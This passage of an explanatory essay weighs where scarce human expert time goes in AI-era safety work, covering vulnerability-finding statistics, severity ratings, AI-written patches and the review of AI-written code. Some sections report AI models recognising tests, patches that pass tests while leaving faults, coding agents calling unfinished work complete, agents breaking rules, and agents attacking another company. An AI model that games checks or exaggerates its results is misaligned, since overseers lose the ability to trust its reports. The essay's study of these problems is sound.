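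60 × exp(−m/60).

The slopes of these curves show how much loss the next hour removes, which is 5 × exp(−h/20) for the code and exp(−m/60) for the model. At the start, an hour removes about five units from the code but only one from the model, so the experts begin with the code. After 32 hours, another hour on the code also removes only about one unit. From then on, they should spend three hours on the model for every hour on the code, which keeps the two slopes equal. The final split satisfies

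5 × exp(−h/20) = exp(−(40 − h)/60),

which gives about 34 hours for the code and 6 for the model. The total loss falls from 160 to 72.6. Spending all 40 hours on the code would have been almost as good, leaving 73.5, while spending them all on the model would have left 131.

Suppose AI agents search the code first and cut its expected loss from 100 to 10. If the remaining faults take as long to deal with as before, the first hour of human work on the code removes only half a unit of expected loss. Even the fortieth hour on the model removes slightly more than that, so all 40 hours are better spent on the model. The code may still be easier to test than the model, but that is no longer a reason for people to work on the code.

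All these numbers are invented, and the best split of expert hours depends heavily on them. If the automated search had left a loss of 20 in the code instead of 10, the experts should spend 10 hours on the code. In the original example, raising the model's loss from 60 to 300 changes the split to 10 hours for the code and 30 for the model. Estimates of rare failures can easily be that far off, as the forecasts by Jones and colleagues showed.

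A large loss doesn't justify much work if the work barely reduces it. If the model's loss were 600 but fell only a tenth as fast as in the example, the experts should spend fewer than eight of their 40 hours on the model.

The curves also assume that every hour helps a little, which isn't true of a redesign. Suppose the experts could spend 20 hours building a barrier that halves the harm from any failure, in the code or the model. If they spent the other 20 hours on the code, the total loss would be half of 37 + 60, or about 48, far better than 72.6. The team has to compare whole plans to see this, because a half-built barrier gives no protection and a team that judged each hour separately would never start building it.

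### Four ways to spend the time

People who accept the rule can still disagree about which work removes the most loss. One option is to examine how the model behaves, because automated tools have already searched much of the important code. Automation is less reliable for models, which increasingly recognise tests, and judge models raise too many false alarms to work without supervision. People can invent situations that the model hasn't seen described and read what it does in them. But at five minutes per transcript, a person can read only 480 transcripts in 40 hours, and those would probably not include a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

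Another option is to review the ordinary software that controls the model's permissions and data. If an AI agent can read a payments database but can't change it, it can't send money to the wrong account through that database. The restriction works even against behaviour that no tester has thought of. For example, effective isolation would have kept OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. However, permissions do little against harm from the model's answers, such as dangerous medical advice.

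Experts could instead write specifications and judge which failures matter. Machines can run a million simulated drives overnight, but if the requirement is wrong, as with the two-second braking rule on a wet road, they all check the wrong thing. An hour spent correcting the requirement improves every later test. But the correction doesn't reduce losses by itself, so this work makes sense only if someone then runs the tests and fixes the problems they reveal.

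The remaining option is to redesign the system so that one failure does little harm. Like Mozilla's frozen prototypes, this works even against failures nobody has found. But redesign has a large initial cost and removes useful functions. A delivery robot limited to walking pace is safer, but a customer may not want one that slow.

The best use of limited human effort depends mainly on how the system could cause a catastrophe. For an agent that can spend money or run commands, reviewing its permissions probably comes first, because each restriction guards against many possible failures. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the answers themselves can cause the harm, so people have to examine the model's behaviour and decide which answers are unacceptable.

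### Checking what AI finds

In 2026, finding flaws stopped being the slowest part of securing code. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. People still have to check most findings, report them and repair the code.

The largest public record of this work comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in widely used software with its Mythos models. Partner companies search their own products and mostly keep the results private, but Anthropic (2026) publishes totals for open-source software. On 2 November they were:

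| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only 17% of the total. Maintainers had patched 12% of the findings reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, so these stages don't form a simple sequence.

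Six firms review the findings. They reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says that many confirmed bugs have yet to be reported. The company reviewed about 6,000 findings in the six months to October. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 31,600 would take more than two and a half years, even if the models found nothing new.

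According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2% confirmation rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so a confirmed finding may not lead to a repair. Reviewers also prioritize findings that look serious, so the rate may differ for the rest.

Critics consider the results poor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them after early September, while the models added nearly 12,000 findings. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 also includes patches that maintainers released without replying to the report. It adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone.

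The broader count was 421 when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined it in September, so it rose by 208, not 15, in about two months. Even so, the models produced 57 new findings for every new patch.

Delay also wastes some of the work. Garrity found 18 published flaws that had already received a patch before Anthropic reported them.

In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers its reports without human review. Its *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes this as a fast track for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The fast track speeds up reporting by leaving maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, to check the reports themselves.

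Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed findings to maintainers who asked for everything. The November total for these direct reports was only 3,225, because Anthropic had found many duplicates among them and stopped counting those, along with some reports it had withdrawn. Some maintainers had presumably spent time checking the same bug twice.

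### Deciding which flaws are serious

The allocation rule also works for a queue of bug reports. Suppose one report has a 90% chance of being real, describes a harm of 10 and takes three hours to deal with. Another has a 20% chance of being real, describes a harm of 100 and takes five hours. Dealing with the first removes 9 units of expected harm, or 3 per hour, and dealing with the second removes 20 units, or 4 per hour, so the maintainer should start with the second. But if the true harm in the second report is 50, dealing with it removes only 2 units per hour, and it should wait. An exaggerated severity rating can therefore delay a more valuable repair.

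Early evidence on Claude's severity ratings was encouraging. In spring 2026, Carlini and colleagues had expert contractors check 198 vulnerability reports by hand. The experts agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

Later results were worse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives May figures for 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as both real and that severe. Garrity reports that, of the published findings that maintainers had also rated by September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe.

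These checks used different samples, so they don't show that the model got worse. Maintainers may also judge severity differently from outside experts, because they know which parts of the code an attacker can realistically reach. But a rating that puts nine in ten findings in the top two levels does little to help experts choose among them. If experts have only a few hours, they may do more good by comparing the possible harm of the worst-looking findings than by confirming that another minor bug is real.

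### Writing the repairs

Fixing bugs also takes people. Mozilla says more than 100 people contributed code to the effort that produced its 423 security fixes in April 2026. Others built the search system, sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla employs many of the people who know Firefox best, an advantage most open-source projects lack. In May, Anthropic reported that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

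The pressure extended well beyond one company's programme. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 high and critical vulnerabilities disclosed by notable organisations in June, 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total for all publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 in November, more than double the figure for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, saw signs in November that the surge in patches had peaked. If it has, some of the people doing this work may soon be free for other work.

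AI can both find flaws and write patches. Anthropic says that in three weeks its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. It attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code, without having to coordinate with volunteers. The figure doesn't show how many of the patches were complete.

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet examined that question by asking ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities. They varied the instructions and the help available. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route for an attack and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Few patches met this standard. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place.

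A test of two AI models on six difficult vulnerabilities can't show how well AI repairs ordinary bugs, and newer models have since replaced both. But the failures matter for deciding where people should spend their time, because a patch that passes its tests looks finished. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that engineers who know the code still have to supervise the repairs.

### Whether people must understand AI-written code

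AI agents also write new code faster than anyone can read it. Agents wrote a Rust version of curl in just over three weeks. A careful reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks, to read it.

Some developers have therefore stopped reading most of the code. Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, describes steps towards automation in which engineers eventually stop reviewing code. When something goes wrong, they ask what information the model lacked and supply it next time. Cherny says each step needs automated review and isolation from other systems, and he advises teams to make sure they can trust one step before moving to the next.

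According to an argument published in August 2026, correcting the results in this way isn't enough. A written specification never includes every requirement, so deciding whether code does what its users intended takes judgement. Repeated correction removes the errors that show up in tests or in a judge model's ratings, but not the errors these checks miss, and it may favour code whose faults are hard to detect.

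People also tend to investigate disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones. Suppose an AI agent writes the program that counts crashes in a braking simulator, and the program leaves out every run in which the camera image arrives late. If the car crashes only in those runs, the report will show no crashes, and nobody will have an obvious reason to look for a mistake.

Faults in testing code matter especially for learned models. Developers can't tell how a network will behave by reading the code that trains or tests it, so they rely on test results, and one fault in the testing code can make all those results misleading. With most software, later use exposes such a mistake. But Bowkis and colleagues, who study the automation of AI safety research, point out that if the mistake makes a dangerous AI system look safe, developers may discover it only after releasing the system.

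Some measurements support the August argument. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for sessions in which a coding agent exaggerated its success, for example by calling unfinished work complete. It found this in 34.7% of one collection of transcripts and 5.7% of another, which came from inside the research organisation Transluce. Another AI model made these judgements, and people checked some of them. METR found that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of apparently successful runs had broken the rules.

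SpecBench tests coding agents by comparing how often their code passes validation tests with how often it passes hidden tests. The 90th-percentile gap grows by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code length. Most failures on the hidden tests came from unusual inputs and from features that didn't work together, not from deliberate cheating. Giving the agents more rounds to improve their code generally didn't help.

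Tests and proofs can replace reading code. Software companies already use code from careless and occasionally dishonest employees, and they manage the risk mainly by checking the work and firing people who behave badly. Where engineers can state a requirement exactly, a proof can do even better. One person reading 200 lines an hour could get through the 26,000 lines that people have to trust in Google DeepMind's Signal proof in a little over three weeks.

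This reply is convincing for properties that a machine can check completely, such as the absence of memory errors. It is weaker for an experiment or a new product, because nobody can write down everything the code should do. If the agent can see the tests, then tests alone are also a poor substitute for understanding, as the incomplete security patches show. Mozilla's advice to keep critical software understandable therefore still makes sense, but people don't need to understand every line equally well. They should start with the code that decides whether a test has passed, the code that grants permissions and the specifications behind any proofs, because a fault there can undermine all the other checks.

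Nobody seems to know how well human reviewers would spot harmful behavior hidden in code. The Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to write innocent-looking C code that secretly did something harmful. In an online debate about what the entries imply for AI-written code, one participant thought competent engineers would catch almost all of them with ordinary tests and tools. The other had looked at the 2008 winners, couldn't tell what was wrong with them, and wanted experiments with real reviewers.

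A team can run a small version of that experiment by planting faults in its code and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 12 of 20, their chance of catching a fault of that kind is roughly 60%. If the team thought there was a 50% chance that the code contained such a fault, a clean review would lower that to about 29%. These estimates will be too optimistic if the planted faults are easier to spot than the ones an AI agent leaves behind, so the team should base the planted faults on mistakes its own agents have made.
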